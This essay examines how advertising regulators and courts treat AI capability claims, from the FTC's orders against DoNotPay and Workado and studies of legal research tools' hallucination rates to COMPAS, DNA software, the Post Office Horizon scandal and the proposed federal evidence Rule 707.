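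Advertisers need no evidence for puffery, which is praise so vague or exaggerated that ordinary buyers do not take it as a statement of fact. In 2000, a federal appeals court ruled on Pizza Hut's suit over its rival Papa John's slogan, "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." The court held that the slogan alone was puffery. It concluded that advertisements comparing the two chains' sauce and dough had turned the slogan into a factual claim, but Pizza Hut still lost because it had not shown that the claim mattered to buyers. By the same reasoning, the maker of the imaginary Model K may call it a brilliant assistant for electricians without testing it, but needs evidence to claim a "90th percentile" score.

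FTC orders often demand "competent and reliable scientific evidence", meaning tests or studies that qualified people have conducted and evaluated objectively, using methods that the profession generally accepts as accurate. The looser standard of "competent and reliable evidence" also admits other evidence based on professional expertise. Both definitions, like the *Frye* test, rely on general acceptance. This is a problem for AI products because researchers still disagree about how to measure them. The law firm Crowell & Moring advised clients in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) that the standard for AI performance claims was still developing and would probably require information about a model's training and testing.

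### DoNotPay's robot lawyer

DoNotPay, a subscription service, advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer". For $36 every two months, it offered help with parking tickets, demand letters, divorce settlements and small claims suits. Its website quoted the Los Angeles Times as saying that the robot lawyer's work was "astonishingly similar" to a human lawyer's. In its complaint, *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*, the FTC traced the quotation to a high-school student's opinion piece on a part of the newspaper's website where young people post their own work.

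The FTC announced its case against DoNotPay in September 2024. It took the company's advertising to mean that the service operated like a human lawyer, applying the law to each customer's facts and avoiding complications such as filing deadlines. According to the complaint, DoNotPay had never tested whether the service did this, had no lawyers checking the quality of the documents, and had employees who had not tested most of the legal features. A customer who wanted to sue over an assault could describe the incident only in a short phrase, and received a half-page demand letter. DoNotPay also promised to find hundreds of kinds of legal violation on a business's website using only the owner's email address.

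DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and it told Gizmodo that they concerned a few hundred customers of services it had long discontinued. The final order in *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*, issued in January 2025, required the company to pay $193,000 and to notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also barred the company from advertising that an online service performs "like a professional in the relevant field" without competent and reliable evidence. This restriction covers law, accounting, medicine, translation, teaching and other fields.

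The order thus addresses whether a test score shows fitness for a job. Although DoNotPay's service used ChatGPT, GPT-4's bar exam result would have been weak support for the company's claim, because the exam does not test whether a chatbot asks a client for the relevant facts.

### Workado's 98 percent

Workado, formerly Content at Scale AI, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. It advertised 98.3 percent accuracy and said the detector was trained on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays. But according to the FTC's complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, students in Norway had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online. They had trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT, and the 98.3 percent came from their tests on academic text.

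The students had also published results for other kinds of writing, where their best accuracy was 74.5 percent and the model recognised only 53.2 percent of the machine-written passages. Workado's customers mostly wanted to check marketing copy, but the company did not run its own tests on such text.

The FTC misstated these figures in its April 2025 press release announcing the settlement. It reported that "independent testing" had found 53 percent accuracy on general-purpose text. The testers were independent of Workado, but they were the model's developers, and 53 percent was the share of machine-written text that the model detected. Accuracy also counts the human-written text that it correctly identified. If half the test passages were human-written, and the 53.2 and 74.5 percent figures come from the same run, the model correctly identified about 96 percent of the human-written passages,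 since 74.5 is the average of 53.2 and 95.8.

An FTC official said in the release that the product "did no better than a coin toss", but the complaint had made that comparison only for machine-written text. On human-written text the product did far better than a coin toss, which would wrongly flag half of it as machine-written. Workado had no support for its 98 percent claim either way, but the agency's announcement omitted a condition, much as the advertisement had.

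The August 2025 final order in *In the Matter of Workado, LLC* imposed no payment. It bars Workado from advertising how well its detectors work unless it has evidence sufficient in "quality, quantity, and timeliness". The DoNotPay order requires only quality and quantity. Timeliness matters for AI products because a detector that worked on last year's chatbots may fail on this year's. Workado must also keep its test data and its reasons for thinking the data suit the product's expected uses, which amounts to requiring an argument about construct validity.

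Two advocacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, wanted the FTC's order against Workado to require independent testing. The FTC refused, saying the duty to hold evidence already covered the problem. Workado can therefore do its own testing, but it risks a penalty of up to $53,088 for each violation of the order.

### Pieces and the one-in-100,000 error rate

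Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of patients' conditions for hospital staff. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001 percent and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. A hallucination is a false or invented statement by a language model. The two limits are the same, because 0.001 percent is 1 in 100,000. The meaning of both claims depends on how Pieces defined "critical" and "severe" and what it was counting.

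If Pieces was counting summaries, it would have needed to check about 300,000 of them without finding a severe error to claim, with 95 percent confidence, a rate below 1 in 100,000. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 100,000, the chance of finding no severe error in *n* summaries would be 0.99999ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *n* is about 300,000. By then, software had written more than 5.4 million summaries for the company's customers, so there were enough to check, but someone qualified would have had to compare the sample with the patients' records.

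In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced that an investigation had found Pieces' figures "likely inaccurate" and that they might have deceived hospitals about its product's accuracy and safety. At least four major Texas hospitals were using the product. Pieces signed an assurance of voluntary compliance, a settlement under which it paid nothing. It must explain clearly what its metrics mean or, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, have an outside auditor substantiate them.

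Pieces denied wrongdoing and stood by its error rate. It told the HIPAA Journal that the rate was the only subject of the agreement and that the attorney general's press release had misrepresented the agreement. The agreement lasts five years, while the FTC's orders last twenty. "Likely inaccurate" is also a cautious phrase, and because the case settled, no court ruled on whether the figures were wrong. The choice between disclosure and audit is still a sensible remedy, because a hospital that knows what "severe" excludes can judge the error rate for itself.

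### Legal research tools sold as free of hallucinations

Academics ran the best-documented test of an advertised capability, the claim that legal AI tools do not invent cases. After *Mata v. Avianca*, legal publishers had a commercial reason to make this claim. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Casetext said that its CoCounsel "does not make up facts". Thomson Reuters, which owns the research service Westlaw and had bought Casetext, said that it avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's content.

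These tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software searches a legal database for relevant documents and a language model writes an answer from them. This should help, because the model no longer depends on what it learned in training. But the search can find the wrong documents, and the model can misread the documents it receives.

Magesh, Surani and colleagues ran the first preregistered test of such products, published as *Hallucination-Free?* (2024). They registered their 202 questions before putting them to the tools, so they could not later select the ones that produced errors. Eighty were general legal research questions, 70 depended on a particular jurisdiction or date, 30 asked for simple facts about cases, and 22 contained a false assumption. The researchers graded the answers by hand. A grader who had not seen the original marks rescored 48 answers and agreed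 with those marks on 85.4 percent, according to the journal version (2025).

Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. This definition covers more errors than LexisNexis's promise of "hallucination-free" citations. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI returned a real case that another judge had decided. The citation met LexisNexis's narrower standard because its link worked, even though the answer was wrong.

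| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 41–42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 19% | 62% | Over 1 in 6 |

Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI all hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without a database. But Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI answered fewer questions than GPT-4, and the answers they gave were not significantly more trustworthy. Westlaw's answers were the longest, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, so they had more room for error. With 202 questions, the 95 percent interval for the hallucination rate is roughly 12 to 22 percent for Lexis+ AI and 27 to 39 percent for Westlaw, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

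The first version, published in May 2024, did not include the Westlaw figure because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to its main research tool. The team instead tested Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only a library of practice guides. Thomson Reuters objected that this product was never meant for researching case law and often declined such questions by design. The objection was fair, though the company's refusals had helped cause the problem. The company also said it had provided access to the right tool in the days before publication, but Magesh and colleagues say access came after their first release. LawSites (2024) reported that in the later test, Thomson Reuters's main tool hallucinated at nearly twice the rate of its competitor's.

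Mike Dahn, who ran Westlaw's product management, answered in a post republished by Practice Source that internal tests showed about 90 percent accuracy "based on how our customers use it". Both results could be true if customers ask easier questions than the researchers did, but outsiders could repeat the academic test and could not check Dahn's. LexisNexis used the study's first version in its advertising, announcing that its product gave accurate answers at more than three times the rate of Thomson Reuters's. The ratio was correct, but the Thomson Reuters product in that comparison was its practice-guide tool, and the same study had found LexisNexis's own claims overstated.

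LexisNexis's "hallucination-free" claim is specific enough to check, so it is probably not puffery. Whether it is deceptive depends on how a reasonable lawyer understands it. LexisNexis offered links to real documents, so a lawyer who also expects the cited case to support the answer is expecting more than the company offered. The company later wrote that its promise was "not perfection" but applied to all linked citations, which made the narrow meaning easier to see.

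### Measurements since 2024

The products in the Stanford study have since changed, and its most direct successor, *VLAIR* (2025), tested different ones. In July 2025, the benchmarking company Vals AI put 200 questions from large law firms to three specialist legal tools and ChatGPT. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers blind, along with answers from practising lawyers who could use any research tool except generative AI. The AI products were 78 to 81 percent accurate. ChatGPT, at 80 percent, matched the average of the specialist tools, though their answers cited better sources. On a combined score for accuracy, citations and presentation, the AI products got 74 to 78 percent and the lawyers 69 percent.

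Neither LexisNexis nor Westlaw appears in these results. Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private. The published scores probably overstate how well the market as a whole performs, because vendors with poor scores have the most reason to withdraw.

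Alexi, one of the specialist tools, soon advertised its result in a press release, citing 80 percent accuracy against 71 percent for the lawyers and claiming that ChatGPT failed to respond four times as often as Alexi did. The last claim was based on eight unanswered questions for ChatGPT and two for Alexi, out of 200, and Vals AI had noted that ChatGPT often earned partial credit on its eight.

Hallucination rates still depend heavily on how a hallucination is defined. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, August 2026) tested eight systems that researchers had built from older and newer models, none of them a commercial product. Between 8 and 48 percent of answers contained at least one claim that the reference material did not support. On questions about European privacy law, one GPT-5 system's rate was 36.2 percent by that definition and 5.3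 percent counting only claims that the material contradicted. A seller could truthfully advertise either number, provided it stated the definition.

Courts also encounter real authorities cited for propositions they do not support, an error that a promise of working links does not cover. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. This error appeared in 933 of the matters. Demir also gave ten models a multiple-choice test of case holdings and sometimes removed the right answer. In those cases, the six text-generating models still chose a wrong holding 38 to 86 percent of the time instead of answering that none applied. Demir tested general models rather than legal research products, but a model is in a similar position when a database search misses the right case.

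### Investors and car buyers

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices statements to investors, has pursued companies for "AI washing", or exaggerating their use of AI. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay $400,000 in total. Delphia had told clients that its machine learning used their personal data to choose investments, and the SEC found that it had no such capability. In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with telling investors that AI completed purchases when contract workers made them by hand. These cases concern whether the technology existed, which is easier to establish than how well it performs.

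In 2022, California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading buyers by calling its driver-assistance features "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", since drivers had to watch the road at all times. Tesla's website stated this requirement, but a disclaimer does not necessarily correct a misleading name, because a buyer may remember only the name. In December 2025 the department adopted an administrative judge's conclusion that the marketing was deceptive, and gave Tesla time to correct it before a suspension of its licence to sell cars would take effect. Tesla stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, and in February 2026 the department dropped the suspension. The capability claim was in the product names rather than in a benchmark result, and the department judged the names by what they led drivers to expect.

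### Where advertising law stops

The FTC's complaints against DoNotPay and Workado concern statements made in connection with "the advertising, marketing, promotion, offering for sale, or sale" of a product, with slight differences in wording between the two. A scientific paper normally falls outside that description. In *ONY v. Cornerstone Therapeutics* (2013), a drug maker sued a competitor over a journal article that favoured the competitor's product. A federal appeals court held that conclusions on an open scientific question, drawn from non-fraudulent data, could not be false advertising. It also protected the competitor's press release because it described the article accurately.

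A seller who repeats research inaccurately gets no such protection. The Norwegian students were free to publish 98.3 percent alongside their weaker results, and the deception began when Workado applied that figure to marketing copy. Casetext's promotional article about GPT-4's 90th percentile was also a seller's claim to buyers, so the FTC could have asked which test takers a reasonable lawyer would assume GPT-4 was compared with. OpenAI's technical report is harder to classify, because the company published it as research on the day it launched GPT-4.

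Interviews can also be treated as advertising. DoNotPay's chief executive talked on television about replacing the legal industry with AI. The company posted the clips on its website, and the FTC treated them as part of the company's advertising. The interviews would have been harder for the FTC to challenge if the company had not reused them.

Congressional testimony is further outside advertising law. Sam Altman told senators in 2023 that GPT-4 was more likely to answer truthfully than comparable models, but he gave no figures. If the claim had appeared on a sales page, the FTC could have demanded the evidence behind it. Witnesses may not knowingly lie to Congress, but they don't have to test their claims in advance. Researchers' warnings about viruses and deception are usually outside advertising law as well, because the researchers are not trying to sell anything. California's SB 53 covers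 part of this gap by banning materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it applies only to developers of the most advanced models.

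## Courts and machine output, from forensic software to proposed Rule 707

Advertising law requires the seller of an AI product to have evidence that it works. At a trial, though, the product's output may be the evidence, and the person it is used against often cannot see the tests behind it. Judges faced this problem well before chatbots, with programs that scored defendants' risk of reoffending, interpreted DNA samples and kept shop accounts. That experience is behind the federal judiciary's effort, begun in 2023, to write an evidence rule for AI.

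### A risk score at sentencing

Police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested Eric Loomis in 2013 as the driver in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included scores from COMPAS, a program sold by Northpointe. COMPAS uses an interview and a person's criminal record to rate the risk of reoffending from 1 to 10, and it rated Loomis high on every scale. The judge mentioned the scores and sentenced him to six years in prison and five more under supervision.

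Loomis argued that he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information, and that he could not check the scores because Northpointe treated its weighting of the factors as a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It reasoned that he could check the answers and records that went into the scores, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But the court required future reports with COMPAS scores to carry warnings, among them these:

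- Northpointe does not disclose how it weighs the factors.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had completed a study of its accuracy in Wisconsin.
- Some studies had questioned whether it rates too many minority offenders as high-risk.
- Its users must keep checking and readjusting it as populations change.

The court also barred judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, since a score describes a group of similar offenders and not the individual. The warnings restore conditions that are usually dropped when a capability claim is repeated in a new setting, such as the comparison group and the date. But none of them gives an error rate, so a judge still does not know how much to discount a score of 8.

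People disagreed about which of COMPAS's error rates mattered. In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Of those marked as likely to reoffend, 61 percent were arrested again within two years. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had given a higher-risk label to 45 percent of Black defendants and 23 percent of white defendants. Northpointe replied that defendants with the same score were about equally likely to reoffend, whatever their race. Statisticians then showed that both sides could be right, because an imperfect score generally cannot be equal on both measures when two groups reoffend at different rates.

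In 2018, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid compared COMPAS with untrained volunteers. COMPAS predicted correctly for about 65 percent of the Broward defendants. The volunteers, who saw seven facts about each defendant, did about as well, at 67 percent when the researchers pooled their answers.

### DNA programs and their code

Crime laboratories often recover a mixture of several people's DNA from an object such as a gun, sometimes with only a few cells from each person. Programs such as TrueAllele and STRmix model the many combinations of people who could have produced the mixture, and report a likelihood ratio:

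LR = P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)

E is the data from the sample, H₁ is the hypothesis that the suspect contributed to it, and H₂ is the hypothesis that an unknown person did instead. A ratio of 1,000 means the data are 1,000 times as probable if the suspect contributed as they are if an unknown person did. The odds that the suspect contributed also depend on the other evidence, so they may not be 1,000 to 1.

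No outside measurement gives the correct likelihood ratio for a sample, so confidence in the program has to come from testing it on samples with known contributors or from inspecting its code. Developers have usually argued that the tests are enough and that the code is a trade secret. A California appeals court accepted a trade secret claim for TrueAllele in *People v. Chubbs* (2015).

Other courts have ordered disclosure. In 2016 Valerie Caproni, a federal judge in Manhattan, made New York City's medical examiner hand over the code of its own DNA program. The defence's expert found that the program discarded some data in a way its documentation had not explained. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered access to TrueAllele's code, about 170,000 lines in all. The developer had offered to let an expert read it, but under restrictions so tight that the defence estimated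 the review would take eight and a half years.

Reading the code would help much less with a language model than with DNA software. A language model's behaviour depends mostly on billions of numbers set in training, and nobody can read a conclusion about a burglary or a wiring fault from those numbers. Testing therefore matters more for chatbots.

### The English presumption and the Post Office

Until 2000, a party that relied on a computer record in an English criminal case had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement after the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, argued that most computer errors are either obvious or come from bad data entry. Courts now apply a common-law presumption that a machine was working properly unless someone brings evidence that it was not.

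Between 1999 and 2015 Britain's Post Office prosecuted more than 700 branch managers for offences such as theft and false accounting. The cases rested largely on shortfalls reported by Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Managers who suspected the software had to produce evidence of a fault, but Fujitsu and the Post Office held the error logs and did not disclose what they knew. In December 2019 a High Court judge found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and in May 2024 Parliament passed an Act that quashed hundreds more.

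In January 2025, after the scandal, the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on replacing the presumption, which was still the law when the ministry stopped taking responses that April. The ministry suggested that any change should cover software-generated evidence but not ordinary digital material such as text messages. American rule-writers had trouble drawing the same distinction.

### Valid in general and valid in this case

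In September 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a group of scientists who advised the White House, published a report on forensic methods such as fingerprint comparison. The report distinguished two kinds of validity that courts had often conflated. A method has foundational validity if studies show that it gives repeatable and accurate results, with a measured error rate, on the kind of material it is used on. It has validity as applied if the examiner could use it reliably and did so in the case at hand. PCAST matched these to Rule 702's separate requirements that the expert's methods be reliable and that the expert apply them reliably to the facts.

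The council said that only tests can establish foundational validity, and that an examiner's long experience cannot replace them. For fingerprints, it concluded that the false-match rate could be as high as 1 in 306 based on one study and 1 in 18 based on another. For DNA mixtures, it found the computer programs valid for samples from up to three people if the smallest contributor supplied at least 20 percent of the DNA.

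Michigan prosecutors soon had a case outside that range. A gun found in Daniel Gissantaner's house bore DNA from three people, and analysts attributed 7 percent of it to him. STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 49 million. The trial judge excluded the result, but a federal appeals court reversed that decision in 2021 in *United States v. Gissantaner*. Among other evidence, the court cited a study in which STRmix correctly excluded non-contributors about 99 percent of the time. A New York judge had excluded STRmix results from a 2016 murder trial, *People v. Hillary*, because the state police laboratory had not validated the program for its own work. TrueAllele had found no support for a match in the same sample.

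PCAST's distinction fits benchmarks closely. A good benchmark can show that a model usually answers a certain kind of question correctly, which is evidence of foundational validity. It provides no information about the particular question that a police officer or an insurance adjuster typed into the model months later, including whether it resembled the ones in the test.

### Three answers from Copilot

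In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York court considered an expert's use of a chatbot. The beneficiary of a family trust complained that the trustee had kept a property in the Bahamas instead of selling it and investing the money. The beneficiary's damages expert had used Microsoft's Copilot to cross-check a calculation of the lost gains. The expert could not recall what he had asked Copilot, name its sources or explain how it worked.

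Judge Jonathan Schopf tested Copilot himself by asking what $250,000 invested in a certain Vanguard fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth on January 31, 2021. He repeated the question on other court computers, and the answers were $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. Copilot's output also included statements that its accuracy depended on its sources and that people should verify anything critical.

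The three answers differ by only about 0.3 percent, less than human experts differ in many disputes. At most one could be right, though, because the calculation has a single correct result once the dates and the treatment of dividends are fixed. Schopf concluded that the variation alone called the tool's reliability into question. A month earlier, Kevin Newsom, the appeals judge who asked three chatbots about "physically restrained", had found similar variation reassuring. Both reactions are defensible, because Newsom was asking how people use a phrase, which varies, and Schopf was assessing a calculation, which should not.

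Schopf's experiment measured consistency, not accuracy, so three identical answers could all have been wrong. He ruled that a lawyer must disclose AI-generated evidence before offering it, and that the court should then hold a hearing under the *Frye* test. He also found faults in the expert's damages figure that were unrelated to Copilot.

### Why the federal judges drafted Rule 707

If an expert witness in federal court relies on an AI system, Rule 702 already lets the judge examine that system. But Rule 702 covers only witnesses, and a party may offer the system's output without an expert. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), the panel of judges and lawyers that drafts federal evidence rules, gave the example in its May report of a facial recognition match presented by someone who only "pressed the button". The main existing check on such output is Rule 901, on authenticity,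 which requires enough evidence for a jury to find that a process "produces an accurate result". The judge need not be persuaded that the result is reliable.

Grossman and Grimm (2025), in *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI Generated Evidence*, describe two rules they had urged the committee to adopt, one for evidence that everyone agrees came from AI and one for suspected fakes. Their rule for acknowledged AI would have amended Rule 901 to require the party offering the output to show that the software gave reliable results in that instance. This requirement is close to what PCAST calls "validity as applied".

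For evidence acknowledged to be AI-generated, the committee agreed in November 2024 to draft a rule applying the standards for expert testimony, according to Law360's *Judiciary Advisers Back Development Of AI Evidence Rules* (2024), which gives DNA software as an example. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) recommended a draft for public comment in May 2025, and the judiciary published it that August as proposed Rule 707. The two-sentence rule would require machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to satisfy Rule 702 if the same conclusion from a human witness would have to. It would exempt the output of "simple scientific instruments".

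The committee held two hearings in January 2026. The agenda for its May meeting (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026) mentions more than 70 written comments, but the minutes record 59 by the February 16 deadline, so the rest probably came late. Of those 59, 3 supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was far too broad, since it could cover faxes and emails. A statement in the packet for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) argued that the committee should write standards for "machine opinions" instead of making judges adapt the vocabulary of human experts to machines. The committee's reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, answered that separate standards would subject an expert who relied on AI to two different tests for the same conclusion.

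The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that promotes free enterprise, told the committee that the text would probably bring more unreliable evidence into trials. Lawyers who agreed feared that a rule setting conditions for AI evidence offered without an expert would look like permission to offer it. In a comment letter quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley who has advised the committee, rejected the premise, writing that "the status quo already allows this."

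The Department of Justice opposed any version of Rule 707. Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, said the problem of parties offering AI conclusions without an expert had not yet arisen, and that judges could already require an expert under their general power to manage trials. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender from Idaho, said defenders were already seeing such evidence. She compared two uses of Cellebrite, a tool that police use on seized phones. A plain copy of a phone's contents may need no expert, but if someone feeds that copy into an AI tool to infer relationships between people, the tool is doing an expert's analysis. Roth made the same distinction and added that a judge could currently admit the analysis through a lay witness without applying Rule 702.

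### The redraft, clause by clause

On May 7, 2026 the committee decided not to send the rule forward. It preferred a redraft with five parts.

| Clause | What the redraft requires | What the 2025 text had |
|---|---|---|
| (a) General rules | If AI output comes in without an expert witness but would fall under Rule 702 as testimony, the party offering it must show that it will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable methods, and reflects a reliable application of them to the case | A cross-reference to Rule 702, covering all "machine-generated" evidence |
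| (b) Establishing admissibility | Ordinarily an expert must explain how the system reliably produced the output; in "exceptional circumstances" the judge may accept other proof of reliability | Nothing on experts |
| (c) Notice | The other side must get reasonable notice, so that it has a fair chance to respond | No notice clause; only the accompanying note discussed it |
| (d) Judicial notice | The rule does not apply to facts a judge may notice without proof | An exemption for "simple scientific instruments" |
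| (e) Definition | AI is a machine-based system that, for objectives people set, can make predictions, recommendations or decisions influencing real or virtual environments | No definition of AI |

Clause (d) would cover, for example, a distance from Google Maps, which judges already accept. Shapiro objected that judicial notice is too subjective to protect forensic tools that courts have long trusted. Roth expected judges to disagree for a while and then settle on a list. She also wanted a good-cause exception to clause (c), because a defendant may not know before trial that an expert will be necessary.

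The definition in clause (e) comes from a 2020 federal statute. It replaces a term that was too broad, but its own scope is still unclear. COMPAS would probably count as AI under it because COMPAS makes predictions to inform decisions about people, although much of the public would call it a questionnaire with a formula. The Department of Justice uses a different definition. Many forensic tools also combine AI with older software.

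Under the draft note to proposed Rule 707, judges should ask whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, and what records it keeps so that others can reproduce or audit the result. They should also ask whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, and whether the opposing party has received enough information about how it works. Copilot's answers in *Weber* would fail on reproducibility. TrueAllele's developer would have had to explain its restrictions on access.

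Under the note, judges should exclude a system's output in most cases if nobody can explain how the system reached its conclusion. The party offering the output may overcome this problem by having an expert describe the system's training and by showing, for instance through validation studies, that its error rate is low. This exception is important for language models, because nobody can fully explain how one reached a particular answer.

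### Where a benchmark would come in

Proposed Rule 707 covers AI output about the facts of a case. A benchmark score would be offered as evidence that the output is reliable. Suppose an insurer sues an electrical contractor after a house fire. One of the insurer's clerks describes the wiring to Model K, the imaginary model that scored 80 percent on the electricians' exam, and K generates the answer that the wiring violated the electrical code. The insurer offers that answer through the clerk. The rule would apply to K's answer, and the insurer would use the 80 percent score to show that the answer came from a reliable method.

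The contractor could reply that the exam questions came with clean descriptions, unlike the clerk's account of a burned house. The contractor could add that the exam left out wiring diagrams and that the company has since changed the model. In each case, the contractor would be arguing that the evidence fails the fourth requirement, that the method fit the facts of the case.

Even a test built for the purpose would not give the probability that K is right about this house, because that depends on how common faulty wiring is among houses that have burned. Suppose researchers give K the records of many houses, and it correctly judges 80 percent of those with faulty wiring and 80 percent of those with sound wiring. If 100 of 1,000 houses have faulty wiring, K flags 80 of them and 180 of the 900 sound ones, so only 80 of its 260 warnings, or 31 percent, are right. If 500 of the houses have faulty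 wiring, 400 of its 500 warnings, or 80 percent, are right.

Many capability claims would fall outside proposed Rule 707. A human expert who testifies that K can do an electrician's work comes under Rule 702. A general remark in an opinion that AI passes professional exams is a legislative fact, which no evidence rule governs. The proposed rule would not cover judges who consult a chatbot themselves, as in *Snell* and *Ross*, because they are not parties offering evidence. It also would not have helped a federal defendant in Loomis's position, because the Federal Rules of Evidence mostly do not apply at sentencing.

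### Can a validation test stand in for an expert?

Capra had written three versions for the May meeting. The strictest required an expert to prove reliability to the judge and also appear at trial for cross-examination, which would in effect merge Rule 707 into Rule 702. The intermediate version required an expert only for the judge's decision to admit the output. The committee chose the most flexible version, which had an exception for other proof. Roth read the phrase "provide an expert" as allowing a written statement in place of testimony, since judges already accept written statements in *Daubert* hearings.

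Commenters who wanted to require an expert every time had the better argument about cross-examination. Even according to the draft note, a jury can weigh a human expert's answers under questioning and may find AI output harder to doubt. The note's remedies are contrary evidence and a warning from the judge that machines make mistakes. Lawyers for Civil Justice, which represents corporate and defence interests, asked in a letter summarised in its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* whether the other side can meaningfully test AI evidence at trial without an expert to question, even after the judge has found it reliable enough to admit.

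Other commenters argued that "unbiased validation tests" alone could prove reliability, and that future systems might validate themselves, which would make a compulsory expert outmoded. PCAST's reasoning gives this some support. A measured error rate is better evidence than the assurance of an expert who has used a program for years, and experts may not be able to say much more about a neural network than how often it is right.

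The exception in clause (b) suits specialised tools much better than general-purpose models. If a program has one job, such as matching bullet casings, researchers can test the whole procedure on realistic samples. The test cases may resemble the case at trial so closely that a written study covers nearly everything the judge needs. A chatbot, however, answers any question in any wording. No benchmark can contain the question the clerk asked, and small changes of wording can change the answer, so somebody has to explain why the test results apply to that question.

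The draft is also vague about tests. The rule refers only to "other proof", and the note to "convincing validation tests and objective studies indicating a low rate of error", without saying how low. The note also covers evaluation by outsiders and suggests research licences as a way to get it. Such licences would address refusals like Thomson Reuters's when the Stanford team wanted to test its legal research tool. The note does not mention the age of a test, though the FTC's order against Workado does. A validation study may be useless if the maker has since replaced the model.

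### The October 2026 meeting

The committee agreed to discuss the redraft and a draft Rule 901(c) on deepfakes, which are convincing fabrications made with AI, at a small conference with technical experts and trial lawyers in the autumn. Under draft Rule 901(c), a party alleging that an item was fake would first need evidence of fabrication. The other side would then have to persuade the judge that the item was more likely than not authentic.

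The meeting took place in Boston on October 15. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that it opened with a panel on deepfakes, which included Farid and people from OpenAI, Meta and NIST. Shira Anderson of OpenAI said she did not believe there would be a scientific method for detecting AI-made images in the future. If she is right, a party can't rely on a detector's advertised accuracy to settle a dispute over authenticity and will need other evidence, such as the file's history. The committee had little evidence of how often such disputes arise. In a survey of federal trial judges, 15 of the 931 who replied had encountered a deepfake challenge.

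Rule 707 has no clear path to adoption. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project because the rules would burden litigators, rule-making is slow and AI is hard to define. Any new version would need another round of public comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* calculated in May 2026 that no form of the rule could take effect for more than three years. By then, a definition written in 2026 or an example drawn from 2026 models may well look dated.

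### Bellin's hearsay alternative

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, thinks the existing rules handle most AI evidence well, because experts must show that their tools are reliable. But he finds that no rule squarely forbids a police officer from telling the jury that ChatGPT picked out the defendant as the culprit. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), states have reached no consensus on how to close this gap, and the proposed federal rule did not survive public comment. Bellin proposes a hearsay solution in his article *Evidence Law's AI Problem and the Hearsay Solution*, which the *Harvard Law Review* will publish.

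Hearsay is a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. Courts normally exclude it because nobody can question the absent speaker. The officer could not tell the jury that an absent detective had named the defendant as the culprit, and a hearsay approach would also exclude ChatGPT's conclusion. Under the federal rules, however, only a person can make a "statement", so courts have generally held that a machine's output is not hearsay.

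The Advisory Committee considered applying hearsay rules to AI output but thought them a poor fit, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. That is an odd reason to admit the output, since the same inability to cross-examine an absent detective is why the jury does not hear the detective's statements.

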